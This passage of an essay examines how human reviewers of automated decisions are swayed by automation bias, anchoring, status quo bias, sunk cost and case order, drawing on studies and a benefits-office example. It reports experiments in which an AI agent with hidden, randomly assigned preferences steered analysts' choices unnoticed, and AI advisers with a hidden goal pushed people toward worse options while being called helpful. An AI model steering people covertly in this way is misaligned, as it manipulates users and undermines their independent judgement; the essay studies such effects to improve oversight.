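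In a smaller study, researchers tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This suggests that a wrong output can alter where people look as well as what they conclude. But the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many errors, so Sánchez is right to treat the result as a signal to follow up.

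Training is the obvious response to automation bias, and the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of the bias rests on the assumption that training helps. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

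Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores average six cases, and in three of them both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those three, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. The training did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, and it does not prove that training is useless.

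Experience may work partly by making people more willing to leave a task unfinished so they can check the output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals talked through their thinking while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less, so a manager who counts completed files would rank them low.

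Experienced people may also be worse at admitting the influence. The Transmitter describes research in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the features of the property and their professional judgement.

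AI support can also help specialists. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez's explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a mark on an image is easy to check because the radiologist only has to look at the marked spot. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one. If that holds outside medicine, the benefits office would do better to show its reviewer the two conflicting income figures than to recommend "refuse, 84".

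### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The trial used Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

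They asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, to evaluate an advisory service for farms. The farming cooperative was fictional and the data synthetic. Each analyst worked with the agent for about an hour and then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. On the way they had to make four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

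- measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by comparing changes over time (a method called difference-in-differences);
- assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled;
- weight farms by production or count each farm equally.

For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

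The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined that option, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time. The share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent leaned towards it than when the agent leaned against it.

Some of this happened because the analysts had not yet formed a view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But prior opinions gave limited protection. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed.

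The agent's lean on the final recommendation shifted it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, though, the coin flips on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's lean on the final question and still reach the conclusion its earlier preferences led to. The same could happen to a reviewer who decides for herself whether to refuse but lets the software decide which months of income to count.

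When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This matters for anyone who relies on written reasons. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

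A reviewer's note in the file is therefore weak evidence that she thought independently. "Employer's letter not credible" may be her own conclusion or one she read in the recommendation at the top of the screen.

The trial has limits that matter for the benefits office. The agent argued for an answer in conversation and did the statistical work, so a bare score of 84 may influence reviewers less. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limits make the 86% figure a poor estimate for any other setting, though they could not plausibly reduce it to 50%.

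A deeper difficulty is that none of the choices had a right answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues measured deference, which is overreliance only if the advice is wrong. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer one defensible method over another may reasonably take the agent's. IT之家 also reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Most organisations would accept deference in return for these gains, and on these figures it is hard to say they would be wrong.

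The harm is visible only across many cases. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty analysts working alone would have disagreed with each other, and a manager could have seen from this that the question was open. If they all use the same agent, they may agree only because they share a source. In a benefits office, reviewers might treat a borderline type of evidence the same way in every file, each believing that she had judged it herself.

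Another experiment covers a case that the Anthropic trial leaves open, in which one answer is better than the rest. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. They made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, from four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. AI advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that participants would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. More than three quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful. Because these were ordinary people facing an adviser designed to mislead them, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a review. But it does show that people can defer even when the choice matters.

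### When looking at the evidence does not help

Two experiments tested in different ways whether people eventually correct a bad recommendation based on the facts of the case, and both had discouraging results.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians repeated evidence that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 on the researchers' scale in both groups.

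The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

Confirmation bias in the search for evidence could explain this. Believing the label, physicians treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left about three untreated patients for comparison. They saw many recoveries but had almost no way of knowing how many would have happened without treatment. In the other group, they left an average of 13 patients untreated, and their average rating was almost exactly right.

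The second experiment contradicts that explanation, or at least shows that it is incomplete. For 118 other physicians, the researchers made the drug useless, so 70% of patients recovered whether they got it or not. The physicians treated only 37% of the patients labeled "hardly sensitive", which gave them plenty of treated and untreated patients to compare, but they still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the other. The correct answer for both was zero.

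Vinas and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from this. Doctors in practice know far more about a patient than a label, and nobody told these physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, so they may have assumed that it had. But the experiment also gave them immediate, truthful feedback on every decision, which the reviewer at the benefits office doesn't get. If she overrides the recommendation and pays, an auditor may later tell her that she was wrong. If she refuses and the woman doesn't appeal, she hears nothing, just as she would if the refusal were correct.

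Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who actively checked an AI's answers. In the second of their two studies, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question they followed the same steps:

1. They gave a first probability for each answer.
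2. They read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The researchers had told them that it was usually but not always right; in fact it was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They gave a new probability.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. They gave a final probability.

The participants had a recorded first opinion, a warning, time, and sources outside the system, which are much better conditions than most reviewers get. Yet after their research they were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even on the questions it had got wrong. The same was true of a group that also had a chance to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not that claim settled the question. In the benefits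 office, the equivalent would be a reviewer confirming that the employer exists, that the payslips are real and that the incomes don't match, and feeling more confident in the refusal after each step.

People moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so some of what they found in their research did influence them. The rise in confidence may also have another explanation. The questions a language model gets wrong may be the same ones on which the internet misleads people, in which case an unbiased researcher would also have drifted towards the wrong answer. Settling this would require a large, randomly chosen group to research the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

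Recchia and colleagues did have a group that did not see the model's answers, but it had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned. Its average score was 73%, practically the same as the 73% and 74% of the two groups that saw the answers, but the spread was very different. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. With ten people this could be chance, but anchoring would produce the same pattern by pulling weak reviewers up and strong reviewers down towards the model's own score of 75%. That would be a serious problem for an office that wants a check on the system, because the strong reviewers are the ones who would have caught its errors.

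### Whether a colleague would do the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object to how researchers interpret trials like the one by Qazi and colleagues. A doctor who reasons worse after reading wrong information from a machine may do so because the information was wrong, and wrong information from a human colleague also does harm. They argue that calling the effect "automation bias" suggests doctors are especially susceptible to errors from machines, which the trial did not show.

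The objection holds for most of the evidence above. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, Qazi and colleagues compared sound advice with flawed advice, and Vinas and colleagues gave every physician an AI label. None of these studies included a group that got the same errors from a person.

There is some evidence that such a group would have done just as badly. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. Vinas and colleagues had also run their patient task earlier with anonymous internet users, without saying that an AI had produced the labels, and found the same pattern. That comparison is loose, since the participants differed too. But Tversky and Kahneman found that even a number from a wheel of fortune can anchor people's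 judgments, so a colleague's advice probably can as well.

A proper test would give reviewers the same files and randomly vary the advice that comes with them. One group would get no advice. The others would get identical advice, partly right and partly wrong, attributed to an AI system, an experienced colleague or no source at all. The researchers would have to state the same track record for the AI and the colleague. Otherwise, reviewers might follow the AI more simply because they believe, correctly, that it is right more often. The researchers would then compare the catch rate and the false override rate between groups. If wrong advice from the AI lowered the catch rate more than the same advice from a colleague, the term "automation bias" would fit. If both lowered it equally, the problem would be how people take advice in general. The experiment would need to be large, because in a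 small one researchers could easily miss a ten-point difference and conclude that the effects were similar.

Even if a machine and a colleague do equal damage per case, they affect an office differently. A colleague offers an opinion on a few hard files, and the quality of those opinions varies from day to day. The software supplies one for every file in the queue, and if it relies on outdated employer records, it will make the same mistake about everyone whose employer has just cut their shifts.

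An office's response should also depend on whether people defer to machines in particular or to whatever answer they see first. A warning about the software addresses only deference to machines. If people defer to the first answer they see, adding a second reviewer won't help much either, as long as she can see her colleague's "refuse" when she opens the file.

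## Why accepting is easier than overriding or stopping: status quo bias and sunk cost

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office reads as far as page nine, believes the employer's letter and concludes that the software is probably wrong about this woman. The reviewer can leave the pre-filled "refuse" in place and open the next file, or she can justify an override and approve, under her own name, a payment that the system advised against.

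Anchoring and confirmation bias affect what a reviewer believes about a case. Status quo bias can make her accept a recommendation she no longer believes is right. The sunk cost effect can keep her, or her manager, on a course that neither would choose if starting today.

### The price of an override

A displayed recommendation works as a default because it stands unless the reviewer acts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even when switching took almost no effort or money, and the bias can also appear when choices are presented on a screen. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot present similar choices after a simple task, and the results matched earlier studies in two of three scenarios. In an office, departing from the default also takes effort, calls for an explanation and exposes the reviewer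 to blame if she is wrong.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which advice can change what a person wants as well as what they believe, because it changes how much each mistake will hurt. If a released defendant reoffends, the judge is in more trouble when the algorithm had advised against release than when it had agreed. Most accounts of advice consider only its effect on beliefs.

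In the simplest version, every override puts the same burden, *c*, on the reviewer. Let *L* be the loss she feels from a wrong decision, whether a wrong refusal or a wrong payment, and let *q* be the chance she gives the recommendation of being right after reading the file.

- If she accepts, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L*.
- If she overrides, she is wrong with probability *q* and pays *c* in any case, so her expected loss is *qL* + *c*.

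She therefore overrides only if *qL* + *c* < (1 − *q*)*L*, which rearranges to

*q* < (1 − *c*/*L*)/2.

If overriding adds no burden (*c* = 0), the threshold is 0.5 and she chooses whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If *c* is 0.4*L*, the threshold falls to 0.3, so she has to be more than 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it.

If she accurately estimates *q* at 0.4 for each of 100 files, accepting them all produces 60 wrong decisions and overriding them all produces 40. She still accepts them, because overriding would cause her 40*L* in trouble and save only 20*L* in mistakes.

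In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, the extra cost falls on the reviewer only if her override proves wrong. Call that cost *b*, for blame. She then overrides if *q* < *L*/(2*L* + *b*), which is a gentler rule:

| Size of the extra cost | Threshold if every override costs *c* | Threshold if only wrong overrides cost *b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2*L* | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.4*L* | 0.30 | 0.42 |
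| 0.8*L* | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| *L* | Never overrides | 0.33 |

The two columns describe different problems. A tedious override form takes the same effort whether or not the reviewer is right, so if it is tedious enough, she will accept a recommendation she knows is wrong. Fear of blame deters her only when she has doubts, because she has no reason to fear blame for an override she is certain is right. If reviewers let obvious errors through, their office should therefore check its forms first. If they catch obvious errors but accept the recommendation in every doubtful case, fear of blame is a more likely cause.

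In both versions, *L* is the loss the reviewer feels, which may be far smaller than the claimant's. The less a mistake troubles the reviewer, the greater the effort of writing a five-minute note seems by comparison.

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the pull toward accepting a recommendation from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the reviewer measures losses relative to the recommendation, and losses count twice as much as gains, her threshold is one third even if nobody will ever check her work.

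They also prove that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none. This happens if the reviewer knows much more than the system but the penalty for deviating is so high that she follows the recommendation anyway. The proof shows only that such cases are possible.

### Judges who already knew the risk level

Testing whether a recommendation changes more than beliefs requires a setting where a recommendation is added but the information stays the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in Kentucky's bail courts. Judges decided bail by phone within minutes, and court officers could tell them whether a prediction tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although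 judges had previously been this lenient in only 32%.

The law did not change how the tool calculated risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. If the new recommendations only conveyed information, judges who already knew the risk level would have had no reason to change their decisions.

Part of that rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient bail to the recommendation itself for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

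The effort of overriding the recommendation can hardly explain this, since a judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the law if a released defendant committed another crime. Judges may also have read the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and felt obliged to follow it. Her results fit either explanation, and neither depends on the recommendation improving judges' estimates of risk.

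*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* gives more direct evidence about blame. Judges in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. An election changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge without changing the facts of the case, as the model requires. Some of the effect could still be ordinary toughness before an election, which judges might have shown without an algorithm.

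The Kentucky recommendation pushed judges towards leniency, while the election made them follow recommendations to detain. A benefits office that displayed "pay" by default would have to worry about paying people who aren't eligible, which is the opposite of the mistake that could harm the woman whose shifts were cut.

### When flagging an error means fixing it

The best experimental evidence on effort comes from the large annotation study mentioned earlier, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table stood a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three features:

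- whether participants who marked a figure as wrong also had to enter the right one;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right. Requiring participants to enter the right figure led them to mark fewer figures as wrong, and so to accept more of the wrong ones. The bonus and the first three figures made no meaningful difference.

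The extra task led participants to catch fewer of the wrong figures but also to leave more of the right ones alone, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra task and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

They would not cancel out in the benefits office. More than half of the figures in the experiment were wrong, whereas an office with a 5% error rate has nineteen right recommendations for every wrong one. The same fall in both rates would leave the office with fewer errors in total, but more of the remaining errors would be wrong refusals. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment.

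Beck and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding work, which fits a long record of similar behaviour in surveys. The extra task may also have helped, since a participant who looked for the right figure might have found that the AI's was correct. Requiring a written note could help in the same way if the reviewer had to cite the page that supports her override, though it would still deter her from some overrides she ought to make.

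Effort was only part of the difficulty. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Making an override easier won't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the recommendation is wrong.

The participants were online workers who handled ten tables each, and nobody would blame them for a bad override. The study also had no group without AI suggestions. It is good evidence that a small amount of extra work changes which answer people give, but it doesn't show how large the change would be for a caseworker with forty files.

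### Making the two answers cost the same

The simplest change is to leave the decision box blank, so that the reviewer has to choose "refuse" or "pay" herself. The classic experiments on status quo bias give reason to expect this to help, but none of the studies above compared a pre-filled decision with a blank one. The effect may be small if "refuse, 84" remains at the top of the screen.

Equalising the effort is harder. An office could require a written reason for accepting as well as for overriding. At two minutes a file, that would add 80 minutes to a day of forty files, and reviewers would soon paste in a standard sentence. The alternative is to make overrides easier. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge whether the output is right and another correct the cases the first group flags. In the benefits office, the reviewer would click "disagree" and a colleague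 would calculate the payment and write up the decision. The benefit may be small, because in Kentucky the recommendation had a large effect even though an override took only a few words.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that staff using IPIC, a British immigration tool, can accept or reject each of its recommendations and have no targets for either. The absence of targets removes one source of pressure, but in a complaint brought by the campaign group Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. Anyone who later reads such a file cannot tell whether the official considered the case at all.

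An office could reduce the effect of blame and still hold reviewers responsible. In the model, blame distorts the decision because it falls on wrong overrides but not on wrong acceptances. If both carry the same extra penalty *b*, the reviewer compares *q*(*L* + *b*) with (1 − *q*)(*L* + *b*), and the threshold returns to 0.5. An office could move towards this by checking accepted recommendations as thoroughly as overridden ones, and by judging reviewers on what the file showed at the time. The evidence from elections suggests that scrutiny matters, but it doesn't test this remedy.

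Making overrides easier also carries a risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. If reviewers are that poor at spotting errors, an annoying form may be keeping the false override rate down. McLaughlin and Spiess also note that if a reviewer's priorities differ from those of the system's designers, a pull towards the recommendation can improve her decisions by the designers' standards. An office that makes overriding easier should therefore measure both rates before and after the change.

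McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. A reviewer who sees no recommendation can't be blamed for departing from one. Withholding it also discards information, but in their model the gain can outweigh this loss.

McLaughlin and Spiess later tested withholding recommendations in an experiment, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024). Each of 1,083 people made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Someone who made the best use of either fact alone would have been right 76% of the time.

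| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same guesses, withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Redesigned recommendations for every applicant | 81.6% |
| Redesigned recommendations, withheld for the same two types | 80.1% |

Withholding some of the standard recommendations worked better than showing them all. Redesigning the recommendations helped more, and withholding some of the redesigned ones brought no further gain. For the redesign, the researchers assumed that participants would hire the engineers whatever the algorithm recommended, because participants knew that every applicant for an engineering job was good. The researchers therefore based the algorithm's recommendations only on applicants for the other two jobs, where people needed help.

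This supports withholding as a way to combine a person's knowledge with a system's information, but it doesn't test withholding as a cure for status quo bias, because participants faced no penalty for deviating and had nobody to fear. They also had an exact description of how the algorithm chose its recommendations, whereas few caseworkers know their software that well. The benefits of good design were clearer among participants who had understood the description.

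### Twenty hours spent on a flag

Status quo bias and sunk cost are closely related. *Status Quo Bias in Users' Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions* (Nugawela and Sedera, 2022) follows Samuelson and Zeckhauser in listing the wish to justify earlier commitments as one cause of status quo bias. In a review, the earlier commitment often begins when a case is flagged.

Suppose the office sends some flagged claims to an investigator, who requests bank statements, rings the employer and interviews the claimant. After twenty hours on one claim, he finds a letter that explains the mismatch. He now thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is ineligible. Finishing the investigation would take another five hours, at €40 an hour, and a justified refusal would save the office €1,000. Continuing costs €200 for an expected benefit of €100, so he should close the case and pay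 the claim. The twenty hours he has already spent don't affect this calculation. The sunk cost effect would lead him to continue because he feels that so much work ought to produce something.

This bias is hard to recognise from records. If one phone call would settle the matter, finishing is sensible because little work remains. Long investigations may also end in refusal more often because investigators drop the weak cases early. A manager who noticed the pattern in the log could not tell whether her staff were biased or good at choosing which cases to pursue.

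Almost no experiments have directly measured the sunk cost effect in people who review automated decisions, and none of the experiments described so far did. The office has to reason from studies of people doing other things, and those studies disagree about whether time and effort produce the effect at all.

The study closest to the subject of automation is about online shopping. In *Beating Irrationality*, Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012) asked whether delegating decisions to software reduces the sunk cost effect. They knew of no earlier research on information technology and this bias. They used records of 6,995 auctions on a German website that charged a fee, typically half a euro, for every bid. In most auctions, losing bidders could still buy the product at a fixed price, minus the fees they had paid. The researchers looked at cases where the product was cheaper elsewhere even after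 that discount, so buying it from the website made no financial sense.

The more people had spent on bids, the more likely they were to buy anyway. This effect was about half as strong for bidders who had let an automated agent bid for them. Herrmann and colleagues think part of the sunk cost effect comes from personal involvement, because the agent spent bidders' money but spared them the effort, suspense and attachment of bidding by hand.

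The comparison included 230 people and 240 of these bad purchases. The researchers compared each person's behavior across auctions, which rules out stable differences between people, such as a general taste for risk. But people chose when to use the agent, and they may have used it for products they cared less about.

Even if the explanation is right, it applies only loosely to a benefits office. Software that gathered the grounds for refusal would save the reviewer the half hour, and perhaps the attachment that comes from having spent it. But she would then start from a finished case against the claimant, which invites anchoring and confirmation bias.

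Responsibility for the time spent may matter more. Herrmann and colleagues cite experiments by Navarro and Fantino in which time produced a sunk cost effect if people had been responsible for investing it. A reviewer who works through a queue does not choose her files, so the half hour she spends on one may have little effect on her decision. To test this, researchers could give reviewers the same file, with the same letter on page nine, and randomly assign them either to assemble the grounds for refusal themselves or to receive them ready-made. A lower override rate in the first group would be initial evidence of a sunk cost effect.

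### Stopping a system that is already paid for

The manager who bought the software is more prone to the sunk cost effect because she is responsible for the investment. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Barry Staw established it in an experiment published in 1976, in which business students acted as executives. Some chose which division of a company should receive research money, and others inherited that choice. They then learned how the division had performed and divided a second round of funds. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.

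A manager can test herself by asking whether she would install the system today if the supplier offered it free. If she wouldn't, the purchase price is no reason to keep it. The cost of retraining staff or leaving a contract early does belong in the decision, because she hasn't paid it yet and can still avoid it.

Organisations usually have several reasons to continue a programme, and outsiders easily mistake the other reasons for sunk cost. Australia's Robodebt scheme, described earlier, is well documented because a Royal Commission investigated it and reported in July 2023. Before comparing tax records with what people had reported, the scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone who had worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have hidden income. The averaged figure stood unless recipients supplied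 other evidence, so the default worked against the people least able to challenge it.

The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had several opportunities to find this out:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not disclose the problem.
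- From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected debts that rested on averaging alone. The government did not appeal against these decisions, and it did not change its practice.
- In August 2018, an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice. The department never had the advice finalised.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts on that basis in November.

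The findings point mainly to motives other than escalation of commitment, although the case resembles it. The political motive was the budget, since ministers had promised savings of more than a billion dollars and stopping would have left a gap in future accounts. There was also a legal motive. Admitting that new debts were unlawful meant admitting the same about old ones, and in 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$721 million. Career concerns also played a part. The Commission concluded that the head of the department that ran the scheme knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, aware that the minister wanted it and that the savings depended on averaging.

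Each of these reasons concerns something that would happen if the scheme stopped, so none is the sunk cost effect. They were still bad reasons to continue, and every new unlawful debt added to what the government would have to repay. Money and work already spent may also have played a part, but the case can't show how large. The scheme outlasted several ministers and a change in the leadership of the department that ran it. Staw's experiment suggests that newcomers should find it easier to stop, because they are not defending their own choice. But these newcomers inherited the promised savings and the legal risk along with the scheme.

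Advising officials to disregard past spending would probably have changed little, because they already had legal advice that the debts were unlawful and could leave it unfinished or keep it out of a proposal. The Solicitor-General's advice came only after recipients had taken the government to court.

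## How the order and number of cases change judgement

The reviewer in the benefits office decides roughly forty flagged claims a day. Her decision on each one may depend on things unrelated to its merits, such as the order of the pages in the file, her decision on the previous claim, how well the software performed during her first weeks, and how many claims she has already decided that day. These effects have different causes, and some push her in opposite directions, though people often call them all "fatigue".

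### The order of pages in a file

If the reviewer updated her odds by the standard rule, as in the earlier calculation with the employer's letter, the order of the evidence would make no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 model describes how people depart from this. In a simplified version, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each item:

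- after evidence against, new belief = old belief − strength × old belief
- after evidence for, new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)

Suppose the reviewer's belief that refusing is right starts at 0.5, and she gives the income mismatch and the employer's letter a strength of 0.5 each. If she reads the mismatch first, her belief rises to 0.75 and the letter then lowers it to 0.375, so she pays. If she reads the letter first, her belief falls to 0.25 and the mismatch then raises it to 0.625, so she refuses. The later item has more effect because the earlier one has moved her belief further from the conclusion that the later one supports.

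Family physicians showed the same pattern in a 1998 study by George Bergus and colleagues. They received identical information about a possible urinary infection in different orders and gave more weight to whatever came last. The model predicts this when people revise their view after each item, but it predicts that early items will count for more when people make one judgement at the end of a short, simple set.

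On this account, page nine is an acceptable place for the letter if the reviewer reads that far. The bigger risk is that she stops at page four. Moving the letter to the front would make sure she sees it, but might reduce its effect on her.

### The case before this one

The best evidence on how one case affects the next comes from *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016), a study of 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in order of arrival, so a weak case should be no more likely after a strong one.

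Asylum judges granted 29% of requests overall. They were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant a request if they had granted the previous one. The gap was 3.3 points after excluding judges who granted or denied nearly everything and comparing only cases of the same type heard on the same day. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. The effect was about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, and smaller among experienced judges.

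Because nobody can say which of the asylum decisions were right, Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Indian loan officers, with ten years' experience on average, judged real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Each session had six files, in an order the officers knew was random. When officers earned the same amount for approving a good loan as a bad one, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points, which implies that the sequence alone reversed about 9% of their decisions. The effect was much smaller when officers were paid for accuracy.

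Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is unlikely to continue by chance. A judge who has just granted two requests expects the next to be weak, and this expectation affects how she assesses it. An alternative is a contrast effect, in which an average case looks poor after a strong one. The judges' decisions were related to their previous decision but not to measures of the previous case's quality. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but the researchers could not rule out a contrast effect. Quotas fit the findings less well, because it mattered which of the last two cases the judge had granted, whereas under a quota only the total would matter.

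This suggests that a long run of refusals might make the reviewer at the benefits office more inclined to pay the next claimant, though I would not expect a large effect there.

The effect was close to zero among judges who granted or denied almost everything, and a reviewer who accepts 95% of recommendations resembles those judges. The effect matters more in queues where both outcomes are common.

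### A new system's first weeks

A system's early record can affect how reviewers treat it long afterwards, because people judge its competence from the first few outputs and interpret later ones accordingly. In a 2021 experiment, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues had 110 people use a tool that recognised activities in cooking videos. Participants who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the tool could do.

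In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, by contrast, it made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were right or wrong. Three figures may be too few for participants to form an impression of the system, or participants may not have noticed the errors, in which case the system's early record would have looked the same to everyone.

That second possibility is a concern in the benefits office. A reviewer who never learns which refusals were wrong will see an early record that looks nearly perfect, however good or bad the software is. An office could start new reviewers on closed cases with known outcomes, include errors at the system's real rate, and tell reviewers the correct answer after each case.

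### The parole judges

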